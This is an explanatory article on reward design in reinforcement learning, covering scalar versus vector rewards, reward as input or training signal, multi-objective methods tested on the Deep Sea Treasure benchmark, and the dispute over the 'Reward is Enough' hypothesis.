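# Scalar or Vector Reward, and Reward as Input or Training Signal

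## What a reward signal is and the two choices in its design

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, without being shown the right answer. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it did. A learning rule then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and language models.

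By convention, the reward is a single number, even when the designer cares about several things. It is also conventionally used to change the system's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often the weights of a neural network), but the system does not receive it as an input when it acts. A designer can drop either convention and keep the other. To see how, we need to look at the learning loop in some detail, using the example of a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. The hospital wants the robot to be fast and not to run into people.

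### The learning loop

The theory divides the world into an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything else. The environment's state at each time step includes where the robot is, where the people are, and how full the battery is. The robot rarely has access to all of this. It gets an observation, such as a camera image of a closed door, which could match many places in the building. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, therefore distinguishes the hidden state of the world, the observation, and the internal state that the agent builds up from past observations and actions. In the simplest formal model, the Markov decision process, all three are the same. The agent observes the whole state, s, and given s, earlier states and actions have no further effect on what happens next.

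The agent then takes an action, a, such as turning left or waiting. The policy, π, is the rule that turns the state into an action. It may involve chance, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The environment moves to a new state s′, a reward r arrives, and the loop starts again.

Textbook models calculate the reward outside the agent, even if the circuit that does it sits inside the robot's casing. The reward defines the task, so the agent should not be able to change it at will. Murphy also draws a version in which the agent works out its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. The formulas below look the same either way. Most of the literature also assumes a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest state and action. For example, a penalty for the third near miss of the day is Markov only if the state includes a count of the earlier ones.

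A single reward is a poor guide to a good trip, since the robot has to cross the building before it delivers anything. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Gₜ is the return from time step t, rₜ is the reward at that step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step before the delivery and 10 for the step that completes it. If it delivers on the third step and γ is 0.9, the return from the first step is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

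Discounting keeps the sum finite when the loop never ends and favours quick results. In Murphy's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a journey. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the journey takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The agent finds out the return only afterwards. A value function, V(s), is a learned prediction of it, the return to expect from state s if the agent goes on following its policy. A close relative, Q(s, a), predicts the return from taking action a first and following the policy after that. The temporal-difference update improves such predictions by correcting each one in the light of the next:

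V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace by", and η (eta) is a step size that limits the size of each correction. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the new state, minus the old prediction. Say the old prediction was 5, the reward for the step was −1, and the prediction for the new state is 8. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the error is −1 + 7.2 − 5 = 1.2, and the prediction rises from 5 to 5.12. The robot makes this correction before the trip ends.

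Given Q, an agent can simply take the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Its parameters, θ (theta), change by

θ ← θ + αA∇log π(a | s; θ)

where α (alpha) is another step size, and ∇log π(a | s; θ), the gradient, points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. A is the advantage, how much better the action turned out than expected; the return minus V(s) will do. Take a policy with one parameter that sends the robot down a shortcut with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0 that is one half, and the gradient for taking the shortcut is 0.5. The robot took it and got 6.2 against a prediction of 5, so A is 1.2. With α = 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the probability of the shortcut goes from 0.500 to 0.515. Had the trip fallen short by the same amount, the probability would have dropped to 0.485.

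The simplest policy-gradient method uses the raw return in place of A. Its updates point in the right direction on average but vary widely from trip to trip, so practitioners subtract a predicted return from the actual one.

### Why one number

Every formula so far treats the reward r as a scalar, meaning a single number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this practice into a general claim in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can fairly be described as maximising the expected value (the average over chance) of the return, which is the running total of a "received scalar signal", the reward. Murphy notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Researchers have worked out conditions under which it holds, and have also argued about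 it in print.

In these formulas, a single number is convenient for both choosing an action and learning. An agent has to rank its options before it can pick one, and any two numbers can be ranked. If Q is 6.2 for the shortcut and 5.1 for the main corridor, the shortcut ranks higher. Learning also needs a number, A, whose sign and size determine which way and how far θ moves along the gradient.

### Several numbers, and where they become one

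The robot could instead receive one score for speed and another for safety. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as a multi-objective Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process except that the reward is a list of k real numbers, one for each objective, written R(s, a, s′) ∈ ℝᵏ. For the robot, k is 2, and a step might earn (1, −2), with 1 for moving a metre forward and −2 for startling a nurse. The return is also a list, because each objective's rewards are summed separately.

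A vector reward, in the sense used here, has components that stay separate until they reach the learner. If an engineer measures speed and safety, adds the two measurements and gives the robot the total, the robot has a scalar reward, however many sensors were used.

Prediction extends easily to vector rewards, because the robot can keep one value function for speed and another for safety and correct each using its own error. Ranking policies is harder. Suppose the robot can choose only among the four policies below, listed with their average returns on both objectives (higher is better). Each of the last three columns combines the two returns into one number in a different way.

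| Policy | Speed | Safety | Equal weights | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Brisk | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Cautious | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Stop-start | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Brisk dominates stop-start because it is better on both speed and safety, so a hospital that cares only about those two objectives has no reason to pick stop-start. Switching between any two of dash, brisk and cautious gains on one objective and loses on the other. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

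Choosing a single policy from the front requires what Vamplew and colleagues call a utility function, a rule that maps the list to one number. Applying this rule is called scalarisation. The most common rule is a weighted sum. Brisk scores highest with equal weights, while cautious scores highest with weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on safety. The last column uses a different rule, which keeps only the smaller of the two returns so that speed cannot make up for poor safety. Brisk scores highest under that rule too.

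The policy update also needs weights to combine the advantages on different objectives. Suppose the shortcut's advantage is +1.2 on speed and −0.5 on safety, so speed alone would make the shortcut more likely and safety alone would make it less likely. With equal weights of 0.5, the combined advantage is 0.35, and the update raises the shortcut's probability. With weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on safety, the combined advantage is 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16, and the update lowers it.

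It also matters when the rewards are combined into one number. With a weighted sum and fixed weights, the engineer can combine them at every step, which gives an ordinary scalar-reward problem. This doesn't work for a non-linear rule, which Vamplew and colleagues stress must be applied to the accumulated return. For example, suppose the robot earns (3, 0) on one step and (0, 3) on the next, with no discounting. Equal weights of 0.5 give 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 when applied at each step, and also 3 when applied to the total of (3, 3). Taking the smaller of the two rewards gives 0 + 0 = 0 when applied at each step, but 3 when applied to the total.

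Scalarisation can wait until after learning. If the utility function is unknown or likely to change, a multi-policy method learns a set of policies, each the best for some setting of the utility function, and someone picks one when the system goes into use. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent of this type, built by Harland and colleagues. It learns a Pareto set of policies, runs one of them, and monitors the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, it outputs an apology, updates its model of the user's preferences, and switches, without retraining, to a policy that fits the updated model.

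### What reads the reward

The other choice is which part of the system receives the reward. In the formulas above, r appears in the temporal-difference error and, through the return, in the advantage, but not in the policy π(a | s; θ). Murphy's general model has the same separation. One function updates the agent's internal state from the last action and the new observation, while a separate learning algorithm takes in the reward and updates θ. Reward in this role is a training signal, or control signal. Monday's scores make the robot more likely to take the shortcut on Tuesday, but its input contains no scores on either day. After training ends, removing the scorer would not change how the robot drives.

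An engineer can also add the last reward to the policy's input, so that the policy becomes π(a | s, rₜ₋₁; θ). This is observed reward, and the policy receives it as another reading, like the battery level. If a cleaner has just mopped the shortcut and the robot's last step earned a reward of −5, the robot can change its next move immediately, without any change to θ. Whether the new move is better depends on how the policy learned to use that input during training.

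A reward command gives the policy a requested return as an input, rather than a reward the robot has already earned. If an operator asks for a return of 6, the policy produces driving to match. A request for 3 should produce different driving from the same parameters. Murphy describes a similar policy, the goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), whose input includes a goal g such as a particular ward. With a reward command, the requested return takes the place of that goal.

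Reward can also serve as evidence about a goal that the system does not know. Suppose the staff want either speed above all or quiet above all, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. After a fast trip, a nurse presses an approval button. Suppose staff who want speed would press it 80% of the time after such a trip, and staff who want quiet would press it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the press raises the probability that the staff want speed from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The robot's goal is still to do what the staff want, not to collect as many button presses as it can.

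Murphy describes a milder version of this. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, the agent can keep a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the reward function and update it after every reward. The agent uses the rewards as evidence about the reward function while still trying to maximise them. More generally, a reward can be both an input and a training signal. A network can read its last reward as an input while training uses that same reward, through the advantage, to adjust the network's parameters.

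None of these roles fixes how many numbers there are. The robot could have any of the following:

| Role of the reward | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | One score sets the advantage | Speed and safety each correct their own value function, and a weighted sum of two advantages changes the policy |
| Observed reward | The input includes the last score, −1 | The input includes the last pair, (1, −2) |
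| Reward command | "Return of 6" | "Speed 7, safety 6" |
| Evidence about the goal | One approval button shifts the odds on what the staff want | Separate ratings for speed and safety shift them |

A network's input is already a long list of numbers, so a second score can be added to it without weights to combine the two. Vamplew and colleagues report that some multi-objective systems make the model's behaviour depend on preference weights, so a user can switch from weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to equal weights. Such weights are an input about the reward and are easy to confuse with a reward command, but they only set how much each score counts and contain no earned or requested score.

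## Learning from two rewards at once: the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark

The hospital robot example gave the returns of all four policies, but a learner usually has to find policies by trial and error, here using a reward that is a list of numbers. Researchers compare methods for doing this on small test problems. A standard one is Deep Sea Treasure, which the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and his co-workers proposed in 2011 as part of a benchmark suite. Its reward has two numbers, one for time and one for treasure. Researchers know its whole Pareto front, so they can check which policies on it a method finds.

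### A submarine and ten treasures

A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid with 10 columns and 11 rows. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, but a move into the sea floor leaves it where it was. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) gives the rest of the rules. The submarine observes only its own coordinates, and nothing in the environment is random. Each step earns −1 on the time objective. The treasure objective stays at 0 until the submarine reaches a treasure, which earns it the treasure's value and ends the episode (one complete run of the task). If the submarine finds no treasure, the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

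Each of the ten columns holds one treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie further from the start. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The treasure worth 1 is one step from the start, so fetching it returns (−1, 1), with time first and treasure second. The treasure worth 124 is 19 steps away and returns (−19, 124). Cassimon and colleagues prove that any policy that bumps into the sea floor or runs out of time is dominated by one that does not. The Pareto front therefore consists of ten policies, each a shortest path to one treasure.

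A weighted sum finds only two of the ten treasures, the 1 and the 124. The weights set a penalty for each step, measured in treasure points. Going for the 124 instead of the 1 gains 123 points and takes 18 more steps, so the two trips tie at a penalty of 123/18, or about 6.8 points per step, where both score about −5.8. To match them, the submarine would have to reach the 50-point treasure in eight steps, but it is further away than that. Raising the penalty hurts the 50 more than the 1, and lowering it helps the 124 more than the 50, so no penalty makes the 50 the best choice. The other seven treasures in between fail for the same reason. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accordingly counts two policies in the benchmark's convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights.

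Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, saw this happen in training. They ran a learner with ten evenly spaced pairs of weights, and from about the 200th iteration it produced only (−1, 1) and (−19, 124). On a plot of treasure against time, the front curves inwards between these two points, a shape researchers call concave, or non-convex.

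The eight missing policies are sensible. An operator whose submarine has air for 18 steps cannot reach the treasure worth 124 and would want the one worth 74, but no choice of weights produces a policy that goes there. Training on one scalar reward can also miss good policies in engineering. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) compares two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study trained a controller on one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of its policies were better than the earlier study's.

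Not every version of Deep Sea Treasure has this difficulty. In a common variant the values run 0.7, 8.2, 11.5, 14.0 and so on up to 23.7, so the gains level off with distance, the front bulges outwards and weighted sums work much better. MO-Gymnasium, a current software library of test problems, uses a convex map by default and offers the concave one as an option. Papers do not always make clear which version they use, so a good score is hard to interpret without the list of treasure values. For example, *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes treasure values that rise exponentially with distance, which is the original pattern, but calls the resulting front strictly convex.

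### Three policies and a coin

In a smaller example, suppose an agent can choose among three policies that return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, they score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). For any w, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4), the only policy that earns reward on both objectives.

Now suppose the user wants balance and scores a result by the smaller of its two numbers. Of the three policies, (4, 4) scores highest, with 4 against 0 for each of the others. But the agent could also flip a coin before each episode to choose between the two extreme policies. Its returns would then average (5, 5), which scores 5. Each episode, though, would return either (10, 0) or (0, 10), both of which score 0. The coin flip is therefore better than (4, 4) if the user cares about averages and much worse if every episode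 has to be balanced.

Write G for the vector return of one episode, u for the utility function and E for the average over chance. The two ways of scoring the coin flip are

Scalarised expected return (SER) = u(E[G])

Expected scalarised return (ESR) = E[u(G)]

SER averages the returns and then turns the average into one number, so the coin flip's SER is 5. ESR turns each episode's return into one number and then averages those numbers, so the coin flip's ESR is 0. The steady policy scores 4 on both. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes.

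The right criterion depends on how people will use the policy. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer tolerates occasional lateness, early days make up for late ones and SER fits. ESR fits if every late arrival brings a fine, because each journey then counts on its own. Van Moffaert and Nowé discuss a medical case with two treatments, one effective but with severe side effects and the other mild but weak. Choosing between them at random may look balanced across many patients, but no patient gets a balanced treatment.

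The same choice determines whether Deep Sea Treasure's eight middle policies are useful. A submarine that goes for the 124-point treasure on 40% of its trips and the 1-point treasure on the rest averages 50.2 points in 8.2 steps, which is better on both objectives than going straight to the 50-point treasure. If SER is the criterion and the operator accepts randomness, the two policies that a weighted sum finds are enough, since mixing them does at least as well on average as any of the other eight. An operator who makes only one trip, or who wants a predictable result, still needs the middle policies.

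Hayes and colleagues report that ESR has been studied far less than SER in multi-objective reinforcement learning, although ESR is the usual criterion in game theory. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third option, which applies the utility function to the reward vector at every step and then sums the results. This gives the wrong answer when the preference is about whole trips, as with the robot that earned (3, 0) and then (0, 3). But it suits preferences about single moments. If high speed and a nearby pedestrian are dangerous only in combination, the penalty should fall on the step where they coincide, and a good total later does not cancel it.

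### How the reward so far becomes an input

With a non-linear utility function, the agent may also need to know what rewards it has already earned. Suppose the hospital robot is halfway through an episode and must choose between a route that earns (4, 0) and one that earns (0, 4), and the staff score the whole episode by the smaller total. If the robot has earned (4, 0) so far, it should take the (0, 4) route, which brings the total to (4, 4) and the score to 4. The other route would bring the total to (8, 0) and the score to 0. If the robot has earned (0, 4) so far, it should take the (4, 0) route instead, even though its position and surroundings are the same in both cases.

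An ordinary value function cannot represent this. Temporal-difference learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the reward now and the value of what follows. Let R⁻ be the vector of rewards already received and R⁺ the vector still to come. Under ESR the agent should maximise E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)], and in general the policy that does so differs from the one that maximises E[u(R⁺)] alone. In the robot's case u(R⁺) is 0 for both routes, so a learner that ignores the past has no reason to prefer either. A weighted sum causes no such trouble, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. (Researchers have proved that, in general, only weighted sums reduce to a scalar Markov reward in this way.)

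The usual remedy is to add R⁻ to the state, which gives an augmented state. The policy becomes π(a | s, R⁻) and takes one running total per objective as input. The observed reward is therefore a total, whereas the earlier example used only the latest score. Reward is an input here only because the utility function requires it.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that a robot with an augmented state needs the scores for as long as it works, unlike one that uses reward only as a training signal. If a human rater supplied the safety score in training, the hospital has to keep paying the rater or find a substitute. Augmenting the state also makes the table of predictions larger. Even in Deep Sea Treasure, where the running total before a find is just the number of steps taken, a limit of 1,000 steps could turn 60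 reachable cells into as many as 60,000 combinations of cell and total.

Under SER, running totals may not be enough to choose the best action, because it can also depend on what the robot would have done in a place it never reached. Suppose the robot has earned nothing yet and is equally likely to be sent left or right. On the left it can choose between (10, 0) and (4, 4), and on the right between (0, 10) and (4, 4). If it would choose (0, 10) on the right, then (10, 0) is the better choice on the left, since the averages come to (5, 5). If it would choose (4, 4) on the right, then (4, 4) is also better on the left, since (10, 0) would give averages of (7, 2). Hayes and colleagues trace this point to work on planning from 2007.

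Some methods avoid the Bellman equation. Expected Utility Policy Gradient, a method for ESR that Hayes and colleagues describe, waits until an episode ends, adds the rewards already received to those that followed, and applies the utility function to the sum. It then uses the result where the simplest policy-gradient method would use the raw return.

### Learning one policy with a threshold

The simplest way to learn from a vector reward is to modify Q-learning, a standard method that learns Q(s, a) by temporal-difference updates, so that it stores a list of predictions for each state and action, one per objective, instead of a single prediction. The agent then needs a rule for ranking these lists when it picks an action. A lexicographic rule compares them on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If treasure came first, the submarine would always go for the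 treasure worth 124, and time would only affect its choice of route.

A threshold makes the rule more useful. The operator decides how much treasure is enough, say 50 points, and the rule counts anything above that as 50. Thresholded Q-learning works as follows on the benchmark.

1. In its current cell, the submarine looks up two predictions for each of the four moves, one for time and one for treasure.
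2. It caps the treasure predictions at 50, keeps the moves with the highest capped value, and picks the fastest of those. Now and then it moves at random instead, in order to explore.
3. It makes the move and receives a reward vector, such as (−1, 0).
4. It uses the same rule to find the move it would make next from the new cell, and corrects each old prediction towards the reward plus the prediction for that next move.

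Suppose the old predictions for time and treasure are (−6, 40), the reward is (−1, 0), the predictions for the next move are (−4, 50), and there is no discounting. The errors are −1 − 4 + 6 = 1 for time and 0 + 50 − 40 = 10 for treasure. With a step size of 0.1, the predictions become (−5.9, 41). Both corrections use the same next move. If each objective used its own best next move, the predictions would come to combine the speed of a short trip with the treasure of a long one.

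Once the predictions are accurate, the submarine skips the treasure worth 1, because 1 is below the threshold of 50. The treasures worth 50, 74 and 124 all count as 50, so it takes the nearest of them, the 50, to save time. Other thresholds produce the other policies on the front, one per training run. *gTLO* (2022) combines this kind of ordering with deep networks and tests it on the non-convex map.

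The reward stays a vector throughout learning, and the submarine uses the two numbers together only in step 2, when it ranks its moves. The policy's only input is the position, which is enough here because treasure arrives only at the end. If the threshold were on time, the submarine would also need to track how many steps it had used. With air for 18 steps and 6 already used, it would have to add those 6 to the predicted steps for each route to tell which routes were still acceptable.

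The proofs that Q-learning converges on the best policy cover weighted sums but do not extend to non-linear rules in general. Earlier work also demonstrated significant shortcomings when rewards or movements are random, and *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* examines these. The submarine also has to learn again if the operator changes the threshold.

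### Learning the whole front at once

Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning learns all ten policies in a single run. For each cell and move, it stores the average immediate reward vector. It separately stores the set of return vectors that the submarine could still collect from the next cell, leaving out any that another vector dominates. Adding the immediate reward to every vector in the set gives all the trade-offs available after that move.

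After each step, the submarine updates the average reward with the vector it just received. It then gathers the trade-offs for every move from the new cell, deletes the dominated ones and stores the rest as the new set. Ordinary Q-learning moves one old number towards one new number, but with sets there is no obvious way to tell which old vector should move towards which new one, especially since vectors appear and disappear as the estimates improve. Pareto Q-learning avoids this problem by keeping the average reward separate from the set, so it can replace the whole set at once.

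Van Moffaert and Nowé illustrate it with a small task. The first action earns (0.2, 0.0) and leads to a state with three further actions, which earn (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.6). None of the three dominates another, so all stay in the set. Adding the first action's reward to each gives the options at the start, (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6).

Before the agent can use what it has learned, someone has to pick one of these returns. Say the user picks (2.2, 0.4). After the first action, the agent subtracts the stored average reward of (0.2, 0.0), which leaves a target of (2.0, 0.4), and takes the action that offers that return. Without this running target, an agent that picked any undominated action in each state could start on one good policy, switch to another halfway, and end up with a poor policy overall, whose return matches neither. The target works much like a reward command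 with two numbers. The agent learned its sets of returns from the training rewards, and at run time it chooses actions based on its state and the return it still has to collect.

During learning, the agent also needs a way to choose between actions when each has a set of return vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three methods. The first scores each set by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the returns in the set and a fixed, deliberately poor reference point. The second counts the undominated vectors each action offers. The third picks at random among the actions that offer at least one undominated vector.

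Van Moffaert and Nowé compared Pareto Q-learning with single-policy methods on the original Deep Sea Treasure, averaging over 50 runs and using hypervolume to measure how much of the front each method covered. Weighted sums reached 768, but this figure counts the overlap between their two policies twice, and the exact area is 762. Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, reached 957, although it has no convergence guarantee. Pareto Q-learning was slower at the start but overtook both, and the version that picks at random among undominated actions found all ten policies. They argue informally that the method converges but give no formal proof.

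Convex hull value iteration, an older multi-policy method, keeps fewer vectors because it discards any that are not best for some choice of weights. On the original map, that would again leave the submarine with two policies.

### The cost of more objectives

Extra objectives add little memory when learning a single policy. Deep Sea Treasure has 60 reachable cells and 4 moves, so ordinary Q-learning needs a table of 240 numbers. Two objectives need 480 numbers, and ten would need 2,400.

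One way to cover the whole front is to repeat single-policy learning with different weights. Van Moffaert and Nowé's experiment used ten pairs of weights, spaced one ninth apart. The same spacing takes 55 runs with three objectives, 220 with four and 48,620 with ten. Adaptive searches can skip many of these runs, and Hayes and colleagues also describe methods that reuse what was learned in earlier runs. Ropke's doctoral dissertation (2026) likewise breaks the problem into parts so that established single-objective methods can learn the Pareto front.

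Methods that store sets have a different limit. The sets tend to grow as objectives are added, because it becomes harder for one policy to dominate another. If 1,000 policies had random scores that were independent across objectives, about 7 would be undominated with two objectives, 29 with three and 76 with four. Randomness in the world makes this worse. When a move can lead to either of two cells, Pareto Q-learning has to combine each vector from one cell with each vector from the other, so two sets of 10 produce 100 candidates before pruning.

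Vamplew and colleagues report that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most work considers two to four. They point out that a system built around Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten. Giving each affected person a separate objective could require many more.

### Recent scores

Deep networks have not removed the problem with the concave front. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) tested a network that takes a requested return as input, and the network recovered all ten policies. Of the two baselines, RA found only the extremes, while MONES found more, but the number varied greatly from run to run.

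Wizwand's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning on Deep Sea Treasure*, an automatically compiled leaderboard, lists a newer group of scores dated April 2026. The best possible hypervolume in that group is 9.92. MORL-FB matches it, while Envelope scores 9.91, PD-MORL 9.33 and Pareto Conditioned Networks 8.71. On another measure, which the site labels UT score, Envelope (6.53) and MORL-FB (6.43) are both below the optimum of 6.89.

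These figures are weak evidence about which method is best. A November 2024 entry on the same leaderboard lists a hypervolume of 22,845 for Pareto Conditioned Networks, so the two groups of entries use different scales. Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the treasure values, and the page lists neither. If the April 2026 entries come from a convex map, even a perfect score would be little evidence that a method can find the policies that weighted sums miss.

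A high score would also be weak evidence that a method can handle larger problems. Cassimon and colleagues consider the original too simple for testing deep learning because a table of a few hundred numbers can solve it. Their harder version adds a fuel objective and lets the submarine accelerate, which raises the number of state-action pairs from 240 to as many as 355,740. Most of the increase comes from the new controls and the submarine's velocity, since a third reward adds no states. Minecart, another test problem in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, has three objectives (two kinds of ore, and fuel) and a continuous state space, so a learner cannot list every state in a table.

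## The dispute over "Reward is Enough"

"Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that maximising a single reward could account for general intelligence. One of the four was Sutton, whose reward hypothesis had described goals in terms of a scalar. Vamplew and eleven co-authors replied later that year that the reward should be a vector, and their paper appeared in a journal in 2022.

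### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, memory and language, serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to tell good nuts from bad, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals about the hiding place. None of these abilities needs its own objective. Their evidence from machines includes AlphaZero, a program whose reward in Go is 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames from this reward, although earlier researchers had treated them as separate problems.

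The best-known example in "Reward is Enough" is an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually quarry stone or build a company. Silver and colleagues deliberately chose a trivial reward. They argue that a rich environment demands much the same abilities whatever the reward, so intelligence should emerge under many rewards.

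Sutton's older reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can express any goal, whereas "Reward is Enough" is about what an agent learns while pursuing reward. Course slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single, overarching formulation of the problem. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can achieve a wide variety of goals in different contexts. They offer no guarantee about how quickly such an agent would learn.

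The hypothesis does not specify how many numbers the reward contains, but "Reward is Enough" defines reward as "a special scalar observation" that the environment emits at every time step. If there are several objectives, the environment must therefore combine them before the agent receives the reward. The word "observation" suggests that the agent also takes reward as an input. However, the paper's formula for choosing an action uses the history of observations and actions and does not list reward separately, so it does not show whether the policy takes reward as an input or only learns from it.

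"Reward is Enough" argues that one number is enough because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. A risk-averse utility function is non-linear, so the claim covers more than weighted sums.

### Which problem is the general one

Silver and colleagues list multi-objective learning among several variations on the standard problem, along with restricted environments such as linear or deterministic ones. They argue that a solution to the general problem covers every special case, while a solution to a specialised problem seldom generalises. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that scalar reward is itself the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one component (n = 1). A method that works for any n can therefore handle scalar rewards, but a method built only for scalars cannot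 handle rewards with several components.

They quote Silver and colleagues without the sentence about restricted environments, which comes just before the remark on specialised problems. The full passage is at least partly about environments, but it also mentions multi-objective learning, so the disagreement is real.

The n = 1 argument is correct, but a vector reward does not determine a best policy without a utility function. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post about the reply, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". He may have meant that a list of objectives has no solution without a rule for trading them off, and that adding the rule turns it into a problem with one objective.

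If the utility function is known in advance and applies to each episode separately, an engineer can convert the vector problem into a scalar one by tracking each objective's total outside the agent and rewarding the agent with the utility of those totals. Each formulation can then express the other. The conversion fails if the user cares about averages over many episodes, or if nobody knows the utility function yet. Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority among objectives.

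Besides citing evidence from brains, their reply goes through the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. It accepts that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language. It denies that a scalar explains the full complexity of human language, because a speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing their trust. This example is weak because the return already includes later rewards, so a conflict between now and later does not require two rewards. If deceiving a colleague gains 5 points now and loses 1 point on each of the next ten days, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will not do it.

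The argument about social intelligence rests on a result from game theory. A game with scalar payoffs and finitely many players and moves always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When the payoffs are vectors, there may be no equilibrium, even if everyone knows how the other players value each objective. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of problem are fundamentally different. But the result also makes vector rewards less attractive to a designer, because with them an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

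### When the goal changes

Their best argument concerns preferences that change. Suppose the hospital robot trained with equal weights and learned that its brisk policy scores 6.5. An infection then spreads through the wards, and the hospital changes the weights to 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on safety. The robot cannot convert its old prediction to the new weights, because 6.5 could come from speed and safety returns of (7, 6), which now score 6.2, or (10, 3), which now score 4.4. A robot that predicts speed and safety separately can calculate the new score immediately.

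In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues point out that public attitudes to climate change, animal rights and health have shifted quickly in recent years. After such a shift, a scalar agent could keep its knowledge of how the world works, but it would need many observations of the new reward before it behaved well again.

However, separate predictions are not enough for immediate adaptation. If the robot has learned only about the brisk policy, it can work out that this policy is now worth 6.2, but not that the cautious policy, worth 7.8, is better. It must have learned about the cautious policy in advance, which requires a multi-policy method and more computation. The vector also does not help with a concern it never included. If the hospital begins to care about noise, a robot with scores for only speed and safety has to learn about noise from scratch.

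A designer who uses scalar rewards and has stored the original speed and safety measurements can also recalculate the reward for every past trip and retrain the robot on those records. Silver and colleagues could also answer that a change in preferences is another change in the environment. They imagine an agent that keeps adapting over one long stream of experience. If its reward shifted often enough, maximising reward would require it to detect the shifts and respond. Until it detected a shift, it would keep serving the old preferences, and a hospital in the middle of an outbreak might not want that delay.

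### Specifying, explaining and limiting behaviour

Vamplew and colleagues also expect a vector to be easier to specify. A self-driving car, for example, should save time and energy and avoid harming its passengers, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. With a vector, the engineers can define the measurements and let other people choose the trade-off after seeing which policies are available, which is better than guessing weights before anyone knows what behaviour they produce.

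Someone still has to decide how much risk of injury a saved minute is worth, and the reply cites no experiment in which designers made fewer mistakes with vector rewards. Keeping the scores separate may also let the wrong person make that decision. If the utility function is a setting, the car's owner might be able to turn safety down to zero, which the owner cannot do when the manufacturer adds safety to the reward at a fixed weight.

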